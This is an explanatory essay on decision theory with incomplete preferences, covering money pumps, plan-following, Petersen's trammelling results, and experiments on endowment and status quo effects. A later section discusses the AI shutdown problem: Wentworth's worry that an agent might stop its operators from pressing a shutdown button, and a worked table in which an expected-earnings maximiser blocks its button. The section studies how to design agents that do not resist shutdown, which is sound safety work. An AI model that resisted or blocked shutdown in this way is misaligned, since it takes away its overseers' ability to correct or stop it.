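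An example shows how the conflict can arise. Suppose Kay values money in proportion to its amount, at 0.1 per dollar as before. Then $200 is more than enough to settle her choice between the beach and the course. We add a middle option to the two boxes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Beach and $1 | Course and $1 |
| Middle option | Course and $201 | Beach, but she pays $200 |
| Left box | Course | Beach |

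Compared with the left box, the middle option gives Kay an even chance of gaining $201 or losing $200. She prefers it because that chance is worth 50 cents to her on average. She also prefers the right box to the middle option, because it is worth 50 cents more on both of her utility functions. The Never Worse Principle allows these two preferences, because the left box does worse than the middle option on heads, and the middle option does worse than the right box on tails. By transitivity, Kay should prefer the right box to the left. But the principle rules out this preference, because the left box never does worse than the right one.

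This matters because the proof that plan-following protects Kay assumed that her strict preferences were transitive. Plans that involve chance lead to gambles, and if she obeys the Never Worse Principle, her preferences among gambles can fail to be transitive even if her preferences among the holidays and courses are transitive.

Suppose she can take the left box today or wait until next week, when she will choose between the middle option and the right box. This is the same trap as in the earlier tree with a holiday, a holiday with one painting lesson, and a holiday with daily lessons. She may take the left box today, although she prefers the middle option and could get it by waiting.

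Doody accepts that people with incomplete preferences are already open to money pumps, but he thinks the money pump argument for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness. The results about plan-following give this view some support, because keeping to a plan makes preference gaps harmless in trees like Kay's but isn't enough to make intransitive preferences harmless.

DSM helps Kay more, since it doesn't assume transitivity. Richard Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires only Suzumura consistency of incomplete preferences. Kay's preferences among the three options meet that condition. In the tree just considered, DSM makes her wait for the right box, as it did for the daily lessons.

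Strong maximality, on which DSM is based, can even conflict with Competitiveness. Suppose Kay could also take the right box and leave the dollar behind. She rejects that option because she prefers having the dollar. But without the dollar, both boxes offer an even chance of the beach or the course, and if she regards them as tied, strong maximality requires her to reject the left box too. A defender of Competitiveness could reply that the two boxes aren't tied, because by the small-improvement test, she has a gap between them if adding a dollar to the right box doesn't make her prefer it.

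Those who keep transitivity can draw the opposite conclusion from the example. If Kay prefers the right box to the middle option and the middle option to the left box, she should prefer the right box to the left. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend that preference in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They rely on transitivity, on the sure-thing principle (that we should ignore states in which two options have the same result), and on the claim that we may reason from probabilities at least when nothing incomparable is involved. They also reject the argument that Kay should defer to her fully informed self.

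A weaker principle leaves Kay free to prefer the right box. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes that a person should prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Preferring the right box meets this condition because Kay prefers "beach and $1" to "beach".

The principle matters in other cases. Suppose a shopper can't rank what she has against a trade in which she gains four apples and loses two oranges, or against one in which she gains four oranges and loses two apples. A lottery gives her an even chance of each trade. On average she gains one apple and one orange, and she would happily accept that gain if it were certain. Under the principle, she still shouldn't prefer the lottery to what she has, because she wouldn't prefer either of its outcomes.

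Harvey Lederman, who proposed the principle, shows that it conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete, and he gives up the axiom. But we used independence to show that a chooser's later preferences will agree with the plan she adopted. Without independence, someone with incomplete preferences may face Anna's problem as well as her own, and strictly prefer to abandon her plan when the time comes.

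### Complete preferences can be pumped too

Sally could try to escape Elga's bets by completing her preferences without settling on a precise credence. Many people who dislike ambiguous evidence have complete preferences, and Elga and Gustafsson argue that money pumps can exploit them too.

Suppose Omar has complete preferences. He can bet $100 on whether a fair coin will land heads, or on whether H, the claim about the distant planet, is true. He would rather bet on heads than on H, and against heads than against H, because he trusts the odds on the coin.

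Elga and Gustafsson first show that Omar can foresee that his preferences will reverse. They assume that once he learns something, he ignores the possibilities it rules out. Suppose he is about to learn whether the coin and the planet "match", meaning that either the coin landed heads and H is true, or it landed tails and H is false.

If they match, a bet on heads and a bet on H pay out in the same circumstances, so he is indifferent between them. The same goes for the two bets against. If they don't match, a bet on H pays out exactly when the coin has landed tails, and a bet against H pays out exactly when it has landed heads. Since his preferences are complete, there are only two possibilities for what he will think in that case:

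- He likes a bet on tails at least as much as a bet on heads. Then he likes a bet on H at least as much as a bet on heads, whichever news he gets. Yet at the moment he prefers the bet on heads.
- He prefers a bet on heads to a bet on tails. Then he likes a bet against H at least as much as a bet against heads, whichever news he gets. Yet at the moment he prefers the bet against heads.

Elga and Gustafsson then argue that anyone who foresees such a reversal is vulnerable to a money pump. In the first case, Omar holds a bet on heads, and a dealer will offer to exchange it for a bet on H plus a few cents after Omar hears the news. Omar knows that he will accept. Today he prefers to keep his bet, so he pays the dealer a small fee not to make the offer. He could have kept the bet for free by refusing the exchange.

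Sally's position is better than Omar's. Suppose she gives heads a probability of 0.5, regards the coin as independent of the planet, and holds a $100 bet on heads. The bet is worth $50 to her, so she prefers it to $45. If she learns that the coin and the planet match, her credence in heads widens to her range for H, 0.1 to 0.8, and the bet is worth anything from $10 to $80. If she learns that they don't match, it is worth anything from $20 to $90. Either way, she can no longer rank it against the $45. Decision theorists call this widening of credence "dilation".

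A purely sophisticated Sally might pay to avoid the news, because she can't count on keeping the bet afterwards. If she follows plans, she can plan to keep it, since the news will give her a preferential gap rather than a preference for the cash. She also can't have a full reversal like Omar's, because if she would prefer an option at every probability in her range whichever news she got, she would already prefer it. Omar does come to prefer the exchange, so he would need to be resolute to keep his bet without paying.

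## Does keeping to plans turn incomplete preferences into complete ones?

Keeping to her plans protects Kay from losses, but perhaps only because it makes her act as if she had no gaps in her preferences. Once she has given up six days at the beach (A) for the painting course (B), planning to keep the course, she turns down five days at the beach (A−) every time, as would someone who preferred the course. If her plans settle enough of her choices this way, she might end up choosing exactly as someone with complete preferences would.

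Petersen calls this the Trammelling Concern in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Trammelling occurs when repeated choice shrinks the set of options that a chooser with incomplete preferences may pick. In the worst case, only one option is left each time, and the gaps in Kay's preferences no longer affect what she does.

### One choice doesn't reveal a ranking

Petersen replies by distinguishing what a chooser may do from what she does. Suppose Kay may have A or B, and takes B. She may still take A if the travel agent lets her choose again. If she knew from the start that she could choose again, we can draw both choices in a single tree. Every plan in that tree ends in A or B, so she may follow any of them. Petersen's rule, DSM, limits only which outcomes she can end up with.

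He also gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Both are five metres away, in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat before it drinks. But it could just as well have set off towards the water, so our prediction doesn't show that it prefers hay.

He treats the souring tree the same way. Kay must refuse A− after giving up A, but A− was already unacceptable at the start. So her first exchange hasn't narrowed the set of outcomes she finds acceptable, except by removing A.

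We can see the same thing in a single choice among three options. Let A+ be seven days at the beach and B+ the course with an extra lesson. If Kay can have A, A+ or B, she may take A+ or B. If she takes B, she might still take A+ tomorrow, so she has shown no preference between the two. She hasn't shown indifference either, as a second set of options makes clear.

| Options | What Kay may take | What a complete ranking would need |
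|---|---|---|
| A, A+ and B | A+ or B | A+ and B tied, with A below them |
| A+, B and B+ | A+ or B+ | A+ and B+ tied, with B below them |

No ranking can fit both rows, because A+ and B would have to be tied to fit the first, and A+ would have to be above B to fit the second. So if we described Kay as having complete preferences, we would predict at least one of these choices wrongly.

This can happen within a single tree too. Suppose Kay is planning two trips. This year she can have A or B+, and next year A+ or B. The order doesn't matter to her. She rejects taking A and then B because she could have B+ and then A+, which is better by a day and a lesson. The other three plans are acceptable.

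Someone who ranked all four trips, and valued each trip separately, could not find the same three plans acceptable. Taking A and then A+ differs from taking B+ and then A+ only in the first trip, so A and B+ would have to be tied. Taking B+ and then A+ differs from taking B+ and then B only in the second, so A+ and B would have to be tied. B would then be better than itself, because it would be as good as A+, which is better than A, which would be as good as B+, which is better than B.

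So the plans Kay may adopt reveal the gaps in her preferences, but her choices after adopting one may not. If she takes A this year, DSM requires her to take A+ next year, although she doesn't prefer A+ to B.

### When the tree turns out to be larger

Kay can plan for a chance event because she knows it might happen, but she can't plan for something that has never occurred to her. Petersen calls the second case unawareness and treats it separately from ordinary uncertainty.

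Suppose Kay exchanges A for B, believing that this is her last choice. The agent then surprises her by offering A− for B. If she had known that this offer might come, she would have compared all three outcomes at the start and rejected A−. Instead she faced two separate choices, first between A and B and then between B and A−, and in each, taken alone, she may choose either option. If she must now refuse A− because she could once have had A, her past rules out an option that she would otherwise be free to choose.

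Petersen accepts that this is trammelling. But trammelling doesn't happen if the larger tree contains no new outcomes. Suppose the surprise is that Kay can exchange the course for A again. A and B were both acceptable at the start, and taking other options away can't make either of them unacceptable, so she may still choose either.

To handle new outcomes, he extends DSM to a rule called Global-DSM. Kay joins the new part of the tree to the old one and applies DSM's two conditions as if she had faced the joined tree from the start. She ignores any surprises she might have met on branches she can no longer reach. The joined tree contains A, B and A−, so she must keep the course.

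She could avoid trammelling by applying ordinary DSM to the new part alone. She would then be free to take A−, and might end up with one day fewer than she started with. She didn't foresee this loss when she gave up A, so we can't fault her first choice. But when she accepts A−, she knows she is completing a series of exchanges that leaves her worse off. A chooser who can be surprised therefore has to accept either some trammelling or some losses of this kind.

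Petersen also has to assume transitivity again here, after doing without it earlier. In the earlier example of the three holidays, Kay prefers daily painting lessons (w) to a single lesson (z), prefers z to no lessons (x), and can't rank w against x. Suppose she thinks she is choosing between w and x, and takes x. The agent then offers to add one lesson. She accepts, and ends up with z when she could have had w. Someone with a complete and transitive ranking that agreed with Kay's preferences would have taken w straight away.

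### How much stays open

Petersen puts a limit on trammelling by sorting outcomes into comparability classes. Any two outcomes in the same class are comparable, meaning that the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them, and any two from different classes have a gap between them. Suppose Kay has preferences about just six outcomes: the three beach holidays and three versions of the course (B−, B and B+). The holidays form one class and the courses form another.

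His result assumes that preference and comparability are both transitive and that the trees contain no chance events. Under these assumptions, however the tree grows, Global-DSM leaves the choice open among at least as many outcomes as there are comparability classes.

These outcomes are the best in each class, which for Kay are A+ and B+. She prefers no other holiday to A+, and she can't compare A+ with any course, so no surprise could reveal an option she would have preferred. The same is true of B+. Both outcomes always satisfy both parts of the rule, so if both are available she may take either one, whatever she has done before.

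| What Kay could have had earlier | What she can have now | What Global-DSM permits |
|---|---|---|
| A | B or A− | Only B |
| A+ | B or A | Only B |
| B+ | B or A+ | Only A+ |
| A+ and B+ | A or B | Either |
| Anything | A+ or B+ | Either |

In the fourth row, A and B are both worse than an option she passed up, so neither was more choiceworthy than the other, and she is again free to choose either.

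Petersen describes this result as an upper bound on trammelling, but the bound is loose. Kay's two classes give nine pairs of a holiday and a course, and she is certain to remain free to choose either option only when the pair is A+ and B+. For each of the other eight pairs, there is a possible earlier choice after which she would have to take one option rather than the other. With a hundred holidays and a hundred courses, the guarantee would still cover only one pair.

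The assumption about comparability also excludes gaps that a large enough improvement would close. If Kay would prefer a month at the beach to the course, then the month is comparable with both six days and the course. But those two aren't comparable with each other, so we can't sort the three outcomes into classes. The result fits best where no improvement could close the gap.

Petersen proves these results only for trees that grow, and he leaves combinations of chance and unawareness for later work. His claim that trammelling doesn't occur when Kay knows the whole tree relies on the argument about what she was permitted to do. He acknowledges this is a conceptual argument rather than a theorem, though he thinks sceptics could adapt the formal results to support it.

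### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who with David Lorell had argued that choosers with gaps in their preferences play dominated strategies, objected that Petersen's definition of trammelling misses what matters. He says DSM just "frontloads all the trammelling", because as he understands it, the chooser somehow picks a plan at the first moment and then acts as if she had complete preferences that fit it. It may be impossible to predict which plan she will pick, but he argues that if someone's preferences gradually became complete over the years, we would call that trammelling even if we couldn't predict how they would turn out.

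For example, suppose Kay has a month of beach holidays and knows that she will get four offers of a painting lesson, in exchange for one, two, three and four days at the beach. The lessons are all alike, and she can't say how many days a lesson is worth.

There are sixteen ways to accept or refuse the four offers, and most of them are wasteful. For example, if Kay gives up three days at the beach for one lesson and refuses another that would take only one day, she could have had the same number of lessons and two more days at the beach. An acceptable plan therefore can't include a lesson if it leaves out one that takes fewer days. That leaves five plans, in which she accepts no lessons, all four, or the one, two or three that take the fewest days.

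Once she has adopted one of these plans, she acts like someone with a fixed rate of exchange between lessons and days. If she takes only the two lessons that require giving up the fewest days, we would say that she values a lesson at between two and three days. Similarly, in any tree without chance events, if her preferences are transitive, the outcome of any acceptable plan she adopts comes first in some complete ranking that agrees with all her preferences.

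Petersen can reply that all five plans were open to her and that she might adopt a different one if she started again. This is a good reply to the claim that she has acquired a ranking, but it's less helpful if the tree covers everything she will ever do, because then she will never start again.

Wentworth cares about what the chooser actually does because he and Petersen were discussing AI systems. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley looks for preferences that would make an artificial agent shut down when people want it to and otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proposes giving it a preferential gap between any two courses of events in which it runs for different lengths of time. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer or shorter run, but could still try to do well in whatever time it had. If trammelling turned these gaps into preferences for running longer,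 the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown. Wentworth feared that an agent following DSM might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it.

Petersen agreed that it isn't enough for both outcomes to be permissible at the start, and said this is why Thornley's proposal includes further requirements. He thinks permissibility matters because it is a test of whether the chooser minds which outcome she gets. If Kay may take either the beach or the course, she has no reason to make one of them more likely.

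This reasoning does not extend to the coin toss from the previous section. Suppose that Kay will get A on heads and B on tails unless she exchanges A for B+ or B for A+. She has a preferential gap between the two options in each exchange, yet before the toss she rejects the plan of making neither exchange, because the plan of making both is better. So every plan she finds acceptable includes at least one exchange.

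Wentworth raised a possibility of this kind. He pictures a chooser with gaps in her preferences as a committee whose members want different things. They might make a bargain in which the system causes its own shutdown in some circumstances and prevents it in others, so that each member does better overall. Petersen answered that his results are about a single chooser, not a committee, and that no advance commitment could make a chooser who follows DSM predictably better off by her own preferences. He may be right, but the worry remains, because the reason Kay has nothing to gain from a bargain may be that her plan already contains it.

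They also disagreed about what would count as evidence of a gap. Wentworth proposed looking at revealed preferences, the preferences we would infer from a chooser's behaviour. A system with the right gaps would not use resources to cause or prevent a press of the button, but would use them to get better results whether or not someone pressed it. Petersen pointed out that behaviour usually fits many sets of preferences, especially when we don't know what the chooser believes. But he accepted that the kind of behaviour Wentworth described would indicate a gap.

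By then they had narrowed the dispute to whether a capable chooser who follows DSM would behave this way in a complicated world. Petersen thought his results gave some reason for optimism. But the question remained open, because he hadn't yet worked out formally how a chooser who followed both DSM and Thornley's other principles would behave.

### Gaps that have to last

Thornley's later version of the proposal depends less on how a chooser picks between options when she has no preference. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between "same-length trajectories", courses of events in which they run for the same length of time. He proves that this and other conditions together imply a rule he calls Neutrality+. An agent that satisfies this rule maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each trajectory length is.

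Suppose an agent earns money for its owner and will run for one or two days. It can leave its shutdown button alone or spend 2 dollars' worth of effort blocking it.

| | Earnings if it runs for one day | Earnings if it runs for two | Chance that it runs for only one | Ordinary expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | $10 | $20 | 80% | $12 |
| Block the button | $8 | $18 | 20% | $16 |

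An agent that maximises expected earnings blocks the button, because a longer run is worth more than the effort of blocking. An agent that ignores the probabilities of the two lengths does not block it, because blocking costs 2 dollars whichever length it gets.

Thornley has argued that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse an existing preference. The agent in the table strictly prefers to leave the button alone, so it has no gap here that trammelling could turn into a preference for blocking the button. His argument relies on blocking the button reducing what the agent earns. If it didn't, the agent would earn the same in each column either way and would have no preference against blocking.

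Whether such an agent's preferences become complete may also depend on which options it is comparing. It can't rank a given one-day run against a given two-day run. But if each of its options could lead to either length, it can compare them all by expected utility, and its preferences among those options may be complete. This kind of completeness doesn't threaten Thornley's proposal, because the ranking gives the agent no reason to favour a longer run.

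Researchers have also begun to train for the behaviour itself, which is closer to what Wentworth asked for. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to move around a small grid and collect coins. Pressing a button in the grid gives an agent more time. The training rewards an agent for choosing at random between a short run and a long one, and for collecting as many coins as it can in the time it has.

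Cullen and her co-authors measure the randomness by the entropy of the agent's choices. With two possible lengths, p and 1 − p being the chances of each, this is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An agent that picks each length half the time scores 1 for randomness. If it picks the long run nine times in ten, it scores about 0.47, and if it always picks the long run, it scores 0. So an agent that was permitted to pick either length but always picked the same one would get the lowest score. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for randomness and for collecting coins in the time they had.

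Thorstad thinks this success has a serious drawback. In one of his examples, an agent has two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins in the grid. The trained agent does so only about half the time, and would keep choosing this way however many coins the longer run offered. He compares it to someone who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes, whether or not he ends up in jail. This person ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the trained agent ignores the fact that the button gives it more steps.

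Thorstad also doubts that designers need to accept this drawback. One theorem in Thornley's case that the shutdown problem is difficult assumes that an agent doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with its button. Thorstad objects that an agent with some respect for people's wishes would care, once they had asked it to shut down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues instead that safety does require incomplete preferences. It pairs each of an agent's possible acts with an instruction to shut down or not, and requires preferences about the acts to be independent of preferences about the instructions.

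Thorstad's agent does not miss a gain in Petersen's sense when it leaves coins behind. It has no preference between a short run with one coin and a long run with two, so it loses nothing by its own preferences, just as Kay loses nothing by taking the course instead of seven days at the beach. Whoever wanted the coins does lose something. Opportunism guarantees only that a chooser does well by her own preferences, and a designer who makes an agent's preferences incomplete may want more from the agent than that.

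## Do people keep to plans when they have no preference between the options?

There is little direct evidence. Economists have tested whether people carry out their plans, but mostly where a later preference conflicts with the plan, as Anna's does. Other researchers have looked for preferential gaps, mostly in single choices. Their findings suggest that people often stay with what they have when they lack a clear preference, though not necessarily because they planned to. *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making* points out that most research on risky decisions concerns isolated choices, and that we know relatively little about how people manage a series of linked ones.

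### Sorting people into types

Anna's first tree shows why it is hard to tell what type of chooser someone is. She can go up or down. If she goes up and an unlikely event E happens, she chooses between $1 million for sure and a gamble on $5 million. Suppose several people are in her place.

| Person | First move | If she went up and E happens |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, with Anna's preferences | Up | Takes the million |
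| Sophisticated, with Anna's preferences | Down | No choice to make |
| Resolute, with Anna's preferences | Up | Gambles |
| Maximises expected utility and clearly prefers the gamble | Up | Gambles |
| Maximises expected utility and prefers the million | Down | No choice to make |

A resolute person makes the same moves as someone who wanted to gamble all along, and a sophisticated person makes the same moves as someone who always wanted the million. To tell the people in each pair apart, an experimenter has to know what each would prefer without a plan. The naive and the resolute person also behave the same way unless E happens, which it does only 11 per cent of the time.

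Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, found that most of their subjects were either naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute. Very few were sophisticated.

Hey and Panaccione (2011) got a different result with a different task in *Dynamic decision making*. Their subjects made two decisions about how to allocate a sum of money, with a chance event in between. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic. An allocation can reveal more about a person's preferences than a choice between two options.

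In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues used a similar task, with an ambiguous chance event after each of the two decisions. They offered incentives in only one of the two sessions. They sorted people into myopic, resolute, sophisticated and expected-utility types. Without the expected-utility type, people who fit it can be mistaken for resolute or sophisticated, as the table shows.

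Georgalos (2016) used a portfolio task, also with ambiguous chances. For half his subjects, he couldn't reject the hypothesis that they updated their beliefs in the standard Bayesian way. Most of those who were not neutral towards ambiguity were sophisticated, and few were naive or resolute. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, another version of this research, reports a test that rejects Bayesian updating for more than half the subjects.

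The most common type was naive in one of these experiments, resolute in another and sophisticated in a third. The experiments used different tasks and different methods to classify people, and the same person might plan differently for a portfolio than for a lottery. None of these results is a reliable estimate of the share of naive or resolute people in general.

### Testing the principles instead

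Experimenters can also test a principle of dynamic choice without assigning anyone to a type. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) did this for preferences like Anna's in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*. The common ratio effect is a tendency for people's preference between two prizes to change when the chances of winning them fall in the same proportion.

Cubitt and his co-authors tested four principles and found that people violated timing independence, the principle that a person makes the same choice whether she commits herself before a chance event or chooses after it. Raiffa similarly thought that a person's answers at 8.55 and 9.05 should agree.

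They paid real money without assuming any principle of dynamic choice, which is difficult. Experimenters often ask for many choices and then pay for one at random. But this makes the whole session a decision tree with a chance event in it, so interpreting each answer separately already assumes something about how people behave in decision trees.

In another experiment, *When Allais meets Ulysses*, the same people faced several versions of such problems. Whether they treated a two-stage lottery like a one-stage lottery with the same overall chances depended substantially on the size of the probabilities. We worked out Anna's plans by multiplying the chance of E by the chance of winning the gamble. Someone who doesn't combine the chances this way may see the plans differently, and an experimenter who assumes that she does may assign her to the wrong type.

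None of these experiments distinguishes plan-following from pure sophistication, since the two lead to the same choices when a later preference conflicts with the plan. But if someone keeps to her plan even when she would rather leave it, we would expect her to keep to it when she has no preference either way. Hey and Panaccione's resolute majority may include many people who would follow a plan when they have no preference between the options, if they did in fact prefer to depart from their plans in the experiment.

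### How can an experiment find a gap?

Most experiments make people choose, which hides any gaps in their preferences. The economists Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer designed an experiment in which people could pay to postpone a choice, and treated willingness to pay as a sign of indecision. If Kay were indifferent between the beach and the painting course, she would lose the fee and gain nothing by waiting. If she already preferred the beach, she could choose it now. So if she pays to wait, she may have a gap in her preferences.

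She might also pay because she expects to learn something about the course, or because she dislikes making decisions. Refusing to pay doesn't show that her preferences are complete, since someone with a gap may pick an option without paying. The design can therefore count some people without a gap as indecisive and miss some who have one.

A different approach is to look at many choices by the same person and ask what kind of preferences could explain them. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, found that stable preferences, if allowed to contain ties or gaps, explained the choices of nearly 60 per cent of subjects well. Some of these subjects may have had only ties, so the share with gaps could be smaller.

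Incomplete preferences are also harder to test for than complete ones. If someone chooses the beach over the course, we know that she likes the beach at least as much if her preferences are complete, but only that she doesn't prefer the course if they may be incomplete. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that the test becomes computationally hard when researchers can't choose which sets of options people face.

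### Choosing without a preference

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) give an example of value imprecision in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. A hat is worth somewhere between 10 and 20 dollars to a shopper, and nothing about her values makes the figure more precise. Tradeoffs between qualities can be imprecise in the same way. If she thinks a point of comfort is worth two to three points of style, she won't give up one point of comfort for one of style, but she can't say whether 2.5 points of style would be enough.

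They distinguish this from value conflict, in which a person accepts two ways of evaluating her options and has no principle for deciding between them. Their example is Sartre's student, who is torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother.

*Choices without preferences*, by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie, is about what people do when their preferences leave a choice open. It divides the theory of rational choice into preference theory, which covers how a person ranks her options, and implementation theory, which covers how she acts on a ranking that may have gaps. Under a conservative policy, like Mandler's status quo maintenance, she trades only for something she prefers. Under a coherently arbitrary policy, she picks freely at first and then makes later choices that fit the earlier ones.

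The article uses these policies to explain four kinds of behaviour that economists often treat as irrational. We can illustrate them with the hat and with Kay:

- **The endowment effect.** People ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. A conservative shopper would sell the hat only for more than 20 dollars and buy it only for less than 10, although its value to her is the same in both cases.
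- **Status quo maintenance.** People keep what they have when they could exchange it. Kay keeps her six-day holiday because she doesn't prefer the painting course to it.
- **The sunk cost effect.** People stay with something they have already paid for. Having given up six days at the beach for the course, Kay refuses to exchange the course for five days.
- **Coherent arbitrariness.** People's valuations can start from an arbitrary figure but still fit together. The shopper might price the hat at 12 dollars or at 18. Once she has said 12, she will ask more than that for a better hat.

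The usual explanation of the endowment effect and related behaviour is loss aversion, the idea that a loss matters more to people than an equal gain. On that view, the shopper values the hat more when she thinks about giving it up. On the 2025 account, her valuation doesn't change, but she is reluctant to make a trade that her preferences don't require.

Gal, in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, had already argued that loss aversion was unnecessary. He noted that the choices it was meant to explain also pit the status quo against change, and he argued that people tend to stay put because their preferences are often fuzzy. *Economics without Preferences* (2025), by Mandler, treats such behaviour as a consequence of rationality. Mandler criticises behavioural economics for giving a person a separate preference at every decision, because such a theory risks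 being impossible to refute. Mandler's own account runs some of the same risk. If a person may be conservative in one case and follow precedents in another, we need to know in advance which policy she will use.

### An imaginary mug

The two explanations make different predictions about people who choose between a mug and some money without owning either. If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, the effect should disappear, since these people have nothing to lose. If the cause is that people are reluctant to commit where their preferences are vague, some of the effect should remain.

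The supplement to *Choices without preferences* reports a new study with 470 undergraduates. The researchers adapted a question from an earlier study of vague words. In that study, some Italian participants put the shortest tall man at 181.5 centimetres on average, while others put the tallest man who was not tall at 160.5. Between those heights, people seemed unwilling to say either "tall" or "not tall".

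The students saw a picture of a university mug, and each answered one of four questions. The researchers analysed 464 answers, leaving out any that were imprecise or at least 50 dollars.

| What the students imagined | Question | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| They owned the mug | Above what price would you sell it? | $11.23 |
| They could buy the mug | Below what price would you buy it? | $7.02 |
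| They could have the mug or money | Above what amount would you take the money? | $9.50 |
| They could have the mug or money | Below what amount would you take the mug? | $7.36 |

The difference was $4.21 when people sold or bought the mug, and $2.14 when nobody owned it. Both differences were statistically significant. So about half of the endowment effect remained without any ownership. Loss aversion doesn't explain this remaining half. Gal's tendency towards the status quo doesn't obviously explain it either, because neither the mug nor the money was the status quo.

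Ownership may still make some difference. The larger effect among sellers and buyers could be partly due to loss aversion, though the difference between the two effects was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.079). The students only imagined the mug, and each answered only one question, so we can't say that any individual had a gap between $7.36 and $9.50. Someone who knows she has an exact price, but isn't sure what it is, might answer just as cautiously. The study supports the idea that people avoid committing themselves when a valuation is unclear, but it doesn't establish that their preferences are incomplete.

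### Choices as precedents

The supplement also compares the policies in a computer simulation. Each simulated chooser holds two goods and gets 50 offers to exchange one of them for another. Every good has two qualities, and the chooser prefers one good to another only if it is better overall and no worse on either quality. The two choosers in each pair get the same offers but use different policies when they have no preference. The researchers then check whether one chooser's goods are clearly better than the other's. They run each comparison a million times.

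One policy is to choose at random. Another is to maintain the status quo. The remaining policy is to treat past choices as precedents. If the chooser has picked one good over another, she acts from then on as if she preferred the one she picked, and she accepts whatever follows from her precedents and preferences together.

Following precedents differs from maintaining the status quo. Suppose Kay has booked two trips, a six-day holiday (A) and a painting course (B). An agent offers to exchange A for a longer course (B+), and then B for a seven-day holiday (A+). If Kay maintains the status quo, she refuses both exchanges and misses an extra day of holiday and an extra lesson. If she follows precedents and refuses B+, she has ranked A above B+. Since she already prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, she now has to act as if she preferred A+ to B, so she accepts the second exchange.

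When no precedents were forgotten, a chooser who followed them was never clearly worse off than one who maintained the status quo, and she was clearly better off in 0.34 per cent of runs. Both policies often did better than choosing at random. But when each precedent had a 1 per cent chance of being lost in every round, maintaining the status quo sometimes did better than following precedents, and at 10 per cent its advantage was much larger. A person with a poor memory may therefore do better to keep what she has than to rely on a long record of past choices.

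Following precedents also resembles trammelling, since every arbitrary choice limits later ones. The supplement describes a simpler version in which a person remembers only a range for how much one quality matters compared with another. Each new choice narrows the range, so she moves towards a complete ranking, which she lacked at the start. Kay's plan to keep the course is less demanding, because it needn't affect how she chooses next year.

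These simulated choosers don't know what offers are coming, so they can't plan. To find out whether people follow plans across gaps, researchers would have to show them a tree in advance and ask what they intended and expected to do. They could then test for a gap by slightly improving an option. Part of this could be modelled on the separability experiment in *Are bygones bygones?* by Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), which compares different groups of people, much as we compared Kay with Lena, who got the same offer but had given up nothing. They studied how a person's history might affect her attitude to risk, but we could ask the same question about plans and gaps.

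### What people do and what they should do

Even if most people kept to their plans when their preferences have gaps, it wouldn't follow that rationality requires this. And if most people turned out to be naive, that wouldn't count against plan-following as advice. Gustafsson could accept that people often have gaps in their preferences and still think such preferences are irrational.

McKenzie and his co-authors draw only a limited conclusion about rationality. People often choose differently when the same facts are described in different words. In a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 lives, people tend to choose a certain result over a gamble when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths. Psychologists usually call this an error. But if a person can't rank the two options, she may choose either, so she needn't be choosing badly when her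 choice changes with the description. McKenzie and his colleagues add that people often see nothing unreasonable in such differences, and that hearing arguments for and against consistency does little to change their minds.

This defence works for each choice separately, but Kay can still lose a day over two choices. One brochure may lead her to swap six days at the beach for the course, and another may then lead her to swap the course for five days at the beach.
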